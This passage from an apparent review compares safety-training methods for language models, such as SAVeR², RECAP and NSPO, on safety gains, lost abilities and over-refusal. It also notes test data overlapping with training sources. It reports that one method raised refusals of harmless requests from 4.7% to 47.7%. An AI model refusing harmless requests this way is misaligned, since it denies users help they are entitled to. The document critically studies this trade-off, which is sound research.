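The larger drawback was over-refusal. The model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless requests on three tests before safety training, and 47.7% after training with the four rewards. Sun, Liu and colleagues then added harmless requests that look harmful to the training data, and rewarded the model for recognising them as safe and answering them. That lowered refusals to 22.3%, but average safety on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. This was a better trade-off than training on the STAR-1 dataset, which left refusals at 35.0% and safety at 94.3%. However, the finished model still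 refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as the original.

The paper's main safety and ability scores are identical to those of the version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests. The researchers did not test a model that had both these scores and the 22.3% refusal rate.

They also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Afterwards, the model's reasoning properly identified the risk in 73.0% of its responses to harmful requests, up from 38.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

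### Testing the claims of no tax

A claim that a method avoids the trade-off can apply only to the abilities the researchers measured. The table compares the main tests in the six studies. The last column lists tests that share a source with the data used to protect ability, choose which heads to train, or reduce over-refusal.

| Method | Abilities tested | Over-refusal tests | Tests that share a source |
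|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Knowledge, instructions, altered wording | None | None |
| NSPO | Knowledge, instructions, mathematics, code | None | GSM8K, AlpacaEval |
| Head selection | Knowledge, common sense, mathematics | None | MMLU |
| RECAP | Mathematics | XSTest, Fortress | GSM8K, MATH |
| SafeSteer | Knowledge, instructions, mathematics, code | None | None |
| *SAVeR²* | Knowledge, mathematics, code | XSTest, OKTest, FalseReject | FalseReject |

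Four of the six studies do not report a score for over-refusal, and the *SAVeR²* results show how much can go unnoticed without one. SafeSteer especially needs such a test because its teacher also refuses harmless requests. Its student learns only from harmful requests, which may be enough to keep it from refusing harmless ones.

Good results are easier to achieve when the data used to protect a skill comes from the same source as the data used to test it. NSPO used GSM8K problems to decide which directions to protect and then tested the model on GSM8K. More than half of RECAP's training prompts were mathematics problems from the same sources as two of its three mathematics tests. RECAP's AIME result is a fairer check, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The main results don't include tests of programming or general knowledge, two areas that RECAP did not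 train.

Protecting one ability does not necessarily protect others. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected only the truthfulness gradient, Qwen's SimpleQA score recovered to 3.17, but its IFEval score fell to 61.7, below the 63.2 it reached with no protection. When they protected only the helpfulness gradient, the SimpleQA score stayed at 1.94. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which abilities to protect. None of the main tests in these studies covers translation, which RLHF badly damaged in InstructGPT, or image understanding.

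The comparisons also differ in how much safety they add. Li, An and colleagues started with models that gave harmful answers to at most about 5% of harmful requests, so eliminating those answers would have required only a small change. RECAP and *SAVeR²* had a harder task, because reasoning models start out much less safe. RECAP's results are more convincing because the model became safer without refusing more harmless requests, and the DAPO baseline used the same prompts. Repeating the experiment without the mathematics problems would show whether RECAP itself protects reasoning or whether the mathematics practice is mainly responsible.
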